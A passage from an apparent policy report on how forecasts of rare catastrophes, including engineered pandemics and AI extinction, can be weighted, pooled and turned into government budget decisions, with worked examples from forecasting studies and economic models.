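A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. Roughly one in five of the events they give a 20% chance should happen. Calibration alone isn't enough, because someone who gives the long-run average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A good forecaster also gives higher probabilities on the days when it rains.

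Forecasts on everyday subjects do fairly well by this standard. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often the predicted events happened, although the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

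Checks like this need many more outcomes than rare events provide. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of an engineered pandemic at 3% and another puts it at 0.3%. If the first is right, the chance of a century without such a pandemic is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so an analyst would need roughly 100 years without one to reject the 3% estimate at the usual 5% significance level. A pandemic next year would favour the 3% estimate by ten to one, but it would come too late to inform the budget.

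### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

One way round this is to test experts on related questions whose answers can be checked. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, set out the best-known version, the *classical model*, in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). The analyst asks *seed questions*, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a low figure, a median and a high figure, chosen so that the expert sees a 5% chance that the truth is below the low figure and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. If the expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one answer should fall below the low figure, nine between the low figure and the median, nine between the median and the high figure, and one above the high figure.

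Cooke's calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. The analyst multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for experts who give narrower ranges, and the product sets the expert's weight. Here is an invented example with two experts:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers below the range | 2 | 4 |
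| Answers in the lower half | 8 | 6 |
| Answers in the upper half | 9 | 6 |
| Answers above the range | 1 | 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Share of the weight | 99% | 1% |

Expert B gave narrower ranges, but eight of the 20 answers fell outside them, compared with the two expected for a calibrated expert. The method heavily penalizes this kind of overconfidence.

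The weights can decide whether a programme goes ahead. If A put the chance of the pandemic in the £165 million illustration at 0.3% and B put it at 3%, a simple average would be 1.65%, twice the break-even probability of 0.825%, and the government would fund the programme. The weighted average would be about 0.33%, and the government would not fund it.

This assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the question that matters. That is plausible when an engineer answers seed questions about some valves and then estimates how often other valves fail. For a catastrophe, the analyst has to look for seed questions that are as similar as possible to the question about the catastrophe. One recent experiment comes reasonably close for AI and biological attacks.

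### A laboratory trial as a test of forecasters

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site put 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, in a laboratory for eight weeks. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants received safety training but no instruction in the science, and had to work out for themselves how to do tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy.

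Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with internet access but no AI (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not measure the effect of AI precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

The AI group did better on several other measures. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and for 21 of the 22 monitored steps, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore better evidence that AI helped modestly than that it gave no help.

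AI makes a much bigger difference when the work is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The difference between screen and lab work matters for the 1.5% annual outbreak forecast, which depended on AI matching expert virologists on a troubleshooting test. A model can pass a test like that and still not help a beginner much in the lab. The trial is a reason to lean towards the 0.3%, but not a very strong one for a budget that starts in 2027, because the models it used are more than a year old.

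Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these median forecasts of the share who would complete the core tasks:

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
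| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest. The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but were furthest away, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard it was to learn. The groups were small, though, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The ranking also depends on what the analyst scores. The superforecasters' median forecasts implied that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' implied an increase of a third, which is closer to the 1.4-fold estimate. An analyst who wants to know how much AI adds to biological risk might care more about this ratio than about how many beginners succeed, and would then have some reason to prefer the virologists, even though they did worst on the success rates.

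The same 77 people forecast the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3%, with a lower quartile of 0.005% and an upper quartile of 1%. Even the middle half of the answers spans a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the spread narrowed notably. The narrowing is hard to interpret because the forecasters had also seen each other's answers. Some may have moved because of the evidence and others because they didn't want to be far from the group.

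Parry and colleagues also picked out the 15 people who had best predicted the trial, judged on 12 questions about it. This is a crude form of performance weighting that gives the other 62 people no weight. The 15 had a median outbreak forecast of 0.18% before the results and 0.10% after, so an analyst who trusted only them would cut the estimate by around half. But even these people, who were good at predicting the trial, disagreed widely about the danger, with quartiles of 0.01% and 0.725% before the results.

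This is partly because an outbreak depends on more than beginners' laboratory skill. The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with only 5% of the internet group. Their median risk estimate a little more than doubled, to 0.7%, even though the AI group's success rate was five times as high.

### The record on AI progress

In the laboratory trial, forecasters expected too much of AI. On AI's own test scores, they have expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament, out of 172, that now have answers. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests, and this is the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

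| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the results don't clearly justify giving experts more weight. The experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, which made them less accurate there. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

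The organisers had hoped to use these short-range scores to decide whose long-range forecasts to believe, but they found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100. There is therefore no reason to expect that weighting participants by accuracy would change the overall estimate much.

A bigger surprise has since come in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, only one of which had been solved by 2025. In August and September 2025, 277 experts on the LEAP panel forecast when AI would solve one of these problems or substantially help solve one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), their median forecasts were a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

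About a year later, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that mathematicians and AI models had produced it together. Then, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and confirmed it the next day.

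The LEAP question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which takes at least two years from publication. This result is therefore not as clear a failure for the median expert as it looks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule, and 40% for 2030. A proof published in November 2026 cannot count before November 2028. Under the question as written, a forecast of 10% for 2027 will therefore prove too high, even though AI helped to solve two of the problems in 2026.

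Forecasts made during 2026 are a better test. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. One such miss would prove little, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. It is more worrying that, by Alexander's account, the best forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although he adds that some experts don't think there is a problem.

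An analyst could correct for this by raising the probability of rapid progress. In the simplified two-scenario sum for LEAP, doubling that probability from 20% to 40% raises the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 from 0.26% to 0.45%, which is much less than a tenfold change. The correction also applies only to the pace of progress. Nobody has a track record of forecasting how dangerous AI will be once it reaches a given level, and the laboratory trial suggests that high test scores may not translate quickly into physical effects.

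AI models' forecasts need the same scrutiny. On ordinary questions, they are now about as good as the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by a margin that could easily have been luck. But a budget office needs conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a pandemic if it refuses to fund a programme. Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago.

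### Scoring forecasters against each other

For questions about 2050 or 2100, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which scored participants on how well they predicted the answers of the experts and the superforecasters. This method makes sense if careful work brings people closer to the truth and they have no other clue to what everyone else will answer, because their best prediction of the group's answer is then their own best estimate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are generally hostile to forecasts of extinction, accept in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies.

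In the tournament, people with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risk estimates. Hadshar compares the top-scoring fifth of each group with the whole group. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the five top-scoring AI experts, against 3% among all the AI experts. Among superforecasters, it was 0.088% for the top 16 and 0.38% for the whole group. A budget office that used only the top scorers' estimates would be relying on five people to cut the AI experts' figure by a factor of about twelve.

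Some evidence suggests that people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate on short-range questions, so the superforecasters' lower estimates might be better. But the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group, and many have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they may simply have known what their friends would say.

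A low estimate could also raise someone's score without any friendships. Suppose two people know equally little about AI, and each assumes that superforecasters think as they do. One puts the risk at 0.4% and the other at 10%. The superforecasters' median is 0.38%, so the first person scores almost perfectly on predicting it and the second scores badly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the tournament's medians are now public, so in any repeat, the easiest way to predict what others will say is to start from the old numbers. Forecasts could then converge over the years without new evidence. It seems reasonable for an analyst to show the top scorers' figures as a low case, but not to replace everyone else's figures with them.

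### Whether to use the probabilities at all

Narayanan and Kapoor would go further and keep probabilities of AI extinction out of policy altogether. They argue that a legitimate government owes people an explanation for the burdens it imposes on them, and that "a forecaster said 10%" is not an explanation. Insurers can justify their probabilities by counting accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI, and no comparable theory for predicting it. The estimate therefore rests on the forecaster's judgement, which people might accept if the forecaster had a good enough record.

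They object to relying on records partly for a mathematical reason. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p*, a forecaster who says *q* gets a penalty that is larger on average by (*q* − *p*)² than that of one who says *p*. Saying 1% when the truth is 0.1% adds 0.000081, while saying 60% when the truth is 50% adds 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. Someone could therefore exaggerate every rare danger tenfold and still have an excellent record, as long as they were slightly better than others at ordinary questions.

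Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who both know every true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster had the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, another common measure, it would still take about a hundred million.

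The test needs so many questions because only one in a hundred concerns an event rare enough for the two forecasters to differ. A test limited to rare events would need far fewer. Out of 1,000 independent events that each have a 0.1% chance, about one should happen, while a forecaster who gave each a 1% chance would expect ten. Such a test could identify people who exaggerate small risks in general. The harder objection is that AI extinction may be too unlike anything in the test. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a brilliant election forecaster would not convince anyone that aliens were about to land.

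They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That argument is stronger against a ban on AI development than against a budget line, because paying for a laboratory costs taxpayers money but doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model.

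The usual reply is that a government cannot avoid probabilities, because its budget implies one even if nobody writes it down. It is true that no budget is neutral. In the £165 million illustration, refusing the money implies that the chance of a pandemic is below the break-even 0.825%.

But a budget is much weaker evidence than a forecast of how likely ministers think a catastrophe is. If they refuse to fund a programme, that puts only an upper limit on their probability, and the limit depends on how well they think the programme would work. They might also accept the case for the programme but have a better use for the money. And if ministers avoid unknown odds, as most people do with Ellsberg's urn, no single probability will fit all their decisions.

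The reply is a stronger objection to the alternative that Narayanan and Kapoor propose, which is that governments choose policies that suit a range of estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. A laboratory that also detects natural outbreaks could meet the second condition, but a programme that is useful only in an AI catastrophe cannot, whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a million or one in ten. For such programmes, the rule amounts to setting the probability at nearly zero, which is no better supported by evidence than the estimates they reject. Requiring only that a policy suit the whole range is easier to defend, but somebody still has to decide where the range ends.

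## Turning a probability into a sum of money

To justify a budget, an analyst needs to know the probability of the catastrophe, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the money would avert. The last two numbers can be as uncertain as the probability, and they usually get less scrutiny.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a programme costs *C* a year. Without it, a catastrophe costing *L* has probability *p* of happening in that year, and the programme cuts this probability by a fraction *r*. The expected loss falls from *pL* to (1 − *r*)*pL*, so the programme's expected benefit is *rpL*. Setting that equal to *C* and solving for the probability gives the break-even probability:

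p* = cost / (relative risk reduction × loss)

The programme example uses round, invented numbers. A government can fund a biosecurity programme at $200 million a year or refuse it, and there is no smaller version. The programme would cut by 10% the annual risk of an epidemic costing $1 trillion, which is equivalent to 100,000 deaths at $10 million each. The break-even probability is

$200 million / (0.1 × $1 trillion) = 0.2% a year

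and the expected benefit is $100 billion × *p*. The laboratory trial's forecasters gave probabilities for a 2028 outbreak of about this size, which imply these benefits:

| Forecast | Annual probability | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile, before the trial's results | 0.005% | $5 million |
| Median, after the results | 0.2% | $200 million |
| Median, before the results | 0.3% | $300 million |
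| Upper quartile, before the results | 1% | $1 billion |

The median forecaster would have funded the programme before seeing the results and been indifferent about funding it afterwards. Across the middle half of the group, the programme's value ranges from $5 million to $1 billion, depending on whose forecast is used.

The example assumes that the government's jurisdiction bears the whole $1 trillion loss, but a real epidemic would cross borders. If the jurisdiction bears only a share *k* of the loss, and its analysts count only its own losses, the break-even probability becomes 0.2% divided by *k*. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if the harm fell in proportion to population, its break-even probability would be 5% a year. Britain's would be above 20%, and hardly any forecaster's estimate would justify the programme. If each country paid a share of the cost equal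 to its share of the loss, the break-even probability would return to 0.2% for all of them, which is a strong argument for paying for such programmes jointly.

The 10% is a relative reduction, so the benefit shrinks when the risk does. Some analyses assume an absolute reduction instead. In the programme example, cutting the annual risk by 0.02 percentage points would be enough to break even, whatever the initial risk. This assumption hides the dispute about *p* without resolving it, because whether a programme can achieve that cut depends on the initial risk. A good programme might cut a 0.2% risk by a tenth, but no programme would eliminate a 0.02% risk entirely.

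Delay also raises the break-even probability. If the government pays now and the benefit arrives ten years later, a discount rate of 7% a year roughly halves the benefit's present value and raises the break-even probability to about 0.39%.

### Building up the loss from an engineered epidemic

The $1 trillion is an assumption; a real appraisal would have to estimate the figure. Luca Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the source of the 0.15% and 1.0% annual probabilities for attacks by a lone individual, shows one way to do this. It estimates that about 89,000 people could make a dangerous virus without the authorities stopping them. A tiny fraction of them would try, which gives roughly a 1% chance of an attack in any year. An attack has a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, and such an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million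 people on average.

Righetti's headline result is 2,000 expected deaths a year, rising to 14,000 if AI crosses certain capability thresholds and nobody adds safeguards. To turn the extra 12,000 deaths into money, Righetti uses a US government value of $8.75 million per life:

12,000 × $8.75 million = $105 billion a year

This number is useful, but a budget office should check three of the choices behind it before copying it into a business case.

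Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths a year may be too low by nearly half, because it appears to be the median of the simulations. Expected value requires the mean, which a few simulated epidemics with enormous death tolls pull well above the median. Multiplying the 1.05% annual probability by 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000 deaths a year.

The total also depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a life. Most of the deaths would be outside the United States, and Righetti accepts that lower values are defensible for a global estimate. The 12,000 deaths come to $36 billion at $3 million per life, and to about $16 billion at $1.3 million, the lowest value Righetti lists. Economic damage would add about $0.57 million per death.

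A national agency may count only deaths among its own citizens. If 4% of the deaths were American, a programme that removed a tenth of this threat would be worth $70 million a year to the United States at 2,000 deaths worldwide, and $490 million at 14,000. An agency with $200 million to spend would refuse the programme at the lower death toll and fund it at the higher one, so its decision would depend on whether AI had crossed Righetti's thresholds.

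Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median for the scenario with more capable AI was 8,000 deaths a year, with a range of 550 to 250,000. The agreement between the medians is less reassuring than it would be if the reviewers had answered independently, because they had read Righetti's reasoning first.

### A cost-benefit case for a national package

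In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2025) ask whether ordinary cost-benefit analysis, of the kind agencies use for road safety, already justifies spending more to prevent catastrophes. Some of the best-known arguments for heavy spending rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley leave those people out because they think a government that gave distant generations their full weight would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living voters for tiny reductions in risk, and would soon lose their support.

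Their package covers nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and they expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. From Toby Ord's estimates for the century, they calculate a risk of about 1.85% per decade, and they assume that the package would cut this by 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is

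0.00055 × 330 million × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About $517 billion of it would go to Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley regard these assumptions as conservative. With a cut of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs.

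The weak point is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds consistent with the present evidence and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This thought experiment explains what the assumption means but gives little reason to believe it.

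The package breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 percentage points. If the risk is 1.85% per decade, the package has to remove a thirtieth of it. If the true risk is ten times lower, it has to remove a third, which is much more to expect from laboratories, treaties and research grants. The case for the package therefore still depends on the disputed probability, even though that probability does not appear in the final calculation.

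The package also mixes very different projects. A national network for detecting pathogens in waterways and wastewater accounts for about $122 billion of the itemised cost, while AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. A package can pass the test as a whole even if a large item in it fails, so an analyst should calculate a break-even figure for each part.

Shulman and Thornley make a more persuasive argument in a footnote about pandemics like Covid-19. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, or 1% a year, and the authors think that the pandemic measures in their package could easily cut this risk by a fifth. The benefit would be

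0.2 × 1% × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year

which is more than those measures would cost. One event a century is a thin record, and the fifth is another assumption. But the probability comes from things that have happened, so someone who thinks engineered pandemics very unlikely could still accept the argument.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

All of these sums test a package of fixed size. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what the size should be. The model treats society as a single representative person with income *y*, who divides it between consumption, *c*, and spending against AI risk, *x*. At the end of a period of *T* years, AI either kills everyone or it does not, and the danger is then over. The person chooses *x* to maximise

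*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

Here *u*(*c*) is the utility of consumption during the period, δ(*x*) is the probability of extinction, *V* is the utility of the rest of life if extinction does not happen, and β discounts that future utility to the present. Spending more reduces consumption now but increases the chance of survival.

The probability of extinction depends on spending in this way:

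δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*Nx*)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, so even unlimited spending leaves (1 − φ)δ₀. The effectiveness of spending is α, and *N* people each contribute *x*. Because of the exponential, each further dollar removes less risk than the one before.

At the best level of spending, the last dollar must be worth the same whether the person consumes it or spends it on safety. Economists call this the first-order condition:

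*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*

The left side is the utility of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar would buy, multiplied by the value of surviving. If the left side is larger even for the first dollar, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is zero.

Jones then sets a baseline with a ten-year period and a 1% risk without spending. Spending can remove at most half the risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. A 40-year-old with 40 years left to live will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, so Jones scales the 180 down to 135, and discounting at about 1% a year reduces it to 122. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. It also assumes that the utility of an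 extra dollar falls with the square of consumption, so a dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

With these values, the first-order condition reduces to one equation for *s*, the share of GDP to spend each year:

e^(6.93*s*) = 423 × δ₀ × (1 − *s*)²

| Risk over ten years without spending | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |
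| 0.2% | 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.3% | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |

Jones published the results for 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and gave 0.1% as a case where the best amount to spend is zero. Solving the equation reproduces all four results. The rows for 0.2% and 0.3% are new calculations from the same equation.

When *s* is zero, the left side equals 1 and the right side equals 423 × δ₀. Spending is therefore worthwhile only when δ₀ is above 1/423, or about 0.24%. Just above that threshold, the best budget rises quickly, reaching 2.7% of GDP when the risk is 0.3%.

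The best budget also depends on the other assumptions. If money could remove only a fifth of the risk, rather than half, the best budget at a 1% risk would fall from 15.8% to 5.9% of GDP. Halving the value of life has the same effect as halving the risk, because the equation uses only their product. Making the spending much more effective also lowers the best budget, to 12.5%, because the government gets most of the available benefit with less money. If the person cares about one future generation the size of the present one, the best budget rises to 29.5%.

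Because all these values are uncertain, Jones drew them at random in 10 million Monte Carlo simulations, with the risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was small or hard to reduce.

The 8.1% is the average of the budgets that simulated governments chose, each knowing its own risk exactly. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing the true values, and the 8.1% does not show which budget would be best for it.

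### The national example

In the national example, two experts disagree about the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next ten years if the government spends nothing to prevent it. One says 0.2% and the other says 2%. All other inputs take Jones's baseline values. By the calculation above, the first expert's estimate implies no spending at all, and the second's implies spending 23.2% of GDP a year. For the United States, whose GDP is about $30 trillion, the second figure is about $7 trillion a year.

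The two estimates lie on either side of the 0.24% threshold, so a tenfold disagreement about probability becomes a disagreement between spending nothing and spending nearly a quarter of the economy. If the experts' estimates were 1% and 10%, both would want to spend heavily and would disagree only about how much.

Small changes in the assumptions would raise the first expert's best budget above zero. If spending a year's GDP removed 60% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best budget at a 0.2% risk would be about 1% of GDP, or $300 billion a year. Raising the value of a life from $10 million to just over $11.8 million would also justify some spending, and $11.8 million was the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021. An expert who puts the risk at 0.2% could therefore still think AI safety is worth some money.

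The size of all these budgets raises a more serious problem. Jones estimates that completely removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, and in the model this removes only a third of the risk. By Jones's estimate, the spending isn't worth it, because it costs more than removing the whole risk would be worth.

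The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The government spends the share *s* in each of ten years, but the equation counts that spending only once and expresses the value of life as a multiple of one year's consumption. Counting all ten years divides the 423 by ten, so each budget in the table corresponds to a risk ten times as high. Spending is then worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4%, and the budget of 15.8% of GDP corresponds to a risk of 10%. This correction is this report's calculation from Jones's numbers and does not come from the economists who have commented on the model.

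Under the corrected equation, both experts in the national example would recommend spending nothing. The example still uses the published equation because it is meant to show how different decision rules handle a tenfold disagreement that straddles a threshold. With the corrected equation, two experts at 2% and 20% would produce the same pair of budgets as in the example. But no finance ministry should treat 23.2%, or any other percentage in the table, as advice on how much to spend.

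### What the spending would buy

Even with consistent units, the model requires an estimate of how much safety money can buy, and nobody has measured that. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half the removable risk, and in the simulations varies that fraction evenly from 0 to 99%. The even spread reflects a lack of knowledge, and averaging over 10 million draws from it adds no evidence. Jones also offers a rougher calculation in which spending 1% more reduces the risk by just 0.01% of its value, which leads to a budget of about 1.8% of GDP. In the baseline model, the same 1% increase reduces the risk by 0.275% of its value. That is 27.5 times the effect in the rougher calculation, a larger gap than the one between the two experts' risk estimates in the national example.

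It is unclear what the government would be buying. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, slides for a July 2025 meeting of economists, Lashkari points out that the costs of responding to Covid-19 were well defined, while the nature of an investment against AI extinction is less so. Most proposals for making AI safer would also change how companies develop it, so the cost would include lost or delayed benefits of AI. Lashkari put AI investment at about 1% of American GDP at the time, so Jones's 15.8% would have been about sixteen times what the country was spending to build the technology.

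The value of a life is more reliable, but only for small risks. Agencies typically estimate it from what people will pay to avoid a risk of around 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 for that may be unable to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a risk of 1 in 100. Jones's model allows for some of this, because consumption becomes more valuable to people as they give more of it up. Extrapolating from small risks is much less of a worry in the programme example, since the programme changes each person's risk only slightly.

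Extinction might also be better or worse than the sum of the individual deaths, a question Lashkari raises but does not settle. Counting the loss of future generations would make it worse. But governments have paid much less to avoid extinction than the value of a statistical life would imply, as Chevalier (2025) shows in *Existential AI risk*, using the example of asteroids. Chevalier counts less than $2 billion in US spending on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024, including a successful test in 2022 of changing an asteroid's path, and about $300 million in 2025. Chevalier allows a generous $3 billion for the total and guesses that the work halved the risk of a devastating impact. Dividing the $3 billion by the expected number of American lives saved over ten years gives about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's approach would use.

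The asteroid figure is rough because it assumes that a city-destroying asteroid hitting the United States would kill every American, which exaggerates the number of lives saved. Counting only impacts large enough to threaten civilisation raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, still far below the official one. But past spending doesn't show how much a government ought to spend. Chevalier suggests that people may find very small probabilities hard to understand, in which case the low spending would be a mistake rather than a measure of what people want.

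Chevalier also objects that Jones's single representative person both bears the cost and enjoys the benefit. Americans who stayed at home during Covid-19 mainly protected themselves, and their government could give them the vaccines first. But protection from AI extinction would benefit everyone on Earth, so each country has a reason to let others pay for it. If the United States slowed its AI development, other countries might speed up, which would cancel part of the benefit.

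Jones does not appear to have published a reply to either critic. Jones's slides from August 2025 keep the model and its results but end with a much smaller proposal, to spend a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, which Jones considers straightforward to justify. That is still about 3,700 times the budget NIST has requested for CAISI.

### From the whole economy to an agency's next dollar

A budget office usually decides whether to give an agency the extra money it has requested, not what share of GDP to spend on a danger. An optimal total for the whole economy is a poor guide to that decision. A badly designed laboratory is a waste even if the right total is several percent of GDP, and a few cheap, unusually good projects may be worth funding even if it is close to zero.

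The total also depends on which other catastrophes the government is trying to prevent. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society facing several possible catastrophes may be wrong to avert them all, even if averting each one would pass a cost-benefit test on its own. Paying to avert one leaves people poorer, so they are less willing to pay to avert the next. A country that spent 23.2% of GDP on AI safety would therefore have to reconsider how much to spend on preventing pandemics.

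For small sums, the break-even formula is easier to use. Take the extra $16 million requested for CAISI and the expert who puts extinction at 0.2% over ten years. If extinction would kill 340 million Americans, at $10 million each, the expected loss is

0.2% × 340 million × $10 million = $6.8 trillion

For the expert with the lower estimate, the extra tests would be worth the money if they removed one part in 425,000 of the risk. For the expert who says 2%, one part in 4.25 million would be enough. Jones's curve, which starts from a guess about the effect of spending $30 trillion, implies that the first $16 million would remove about one part in 5.4 million, which is too little to justify the tests on either estimate. Someone who thought that a few good tests might stop the release of one dangerous model could easily believe in an effect a hundred times larger, which would justify the tests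 on both estimates. No evaluation of CAISI could distinguish between these fractions.

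## Combining the estimates into one probability

The break-even formula and Jones's equation each need a single probability, so an analyst with several estimates of the same event has to combine them first, even after deciding how far to trust each forecaster. Linear and geometric pooling are the two standard ways to do this. The choice of method hardly matters when experts roughly agree, but when they differ tenfold or more, it can determine whether a programme goes ahead.

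### Two kinds of average

Linear pooling takes the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities:

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

The weights add up to 1. They could come from a test like Cooke's, but the examples here weight all experts equally.

Geometric pooling works with odds. The analyst converts each probability to odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), raises each to the power of its weight, multiplies the results together and converts back:

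*o* = *o*₁^*w*₁ × *o*₂^*w*₂ × … × *o*ₙ^*w*ₙ, then *p* = *o*/(1 + *o*)

With two equally weighted experts, this means taking the square root of the product of their odds.

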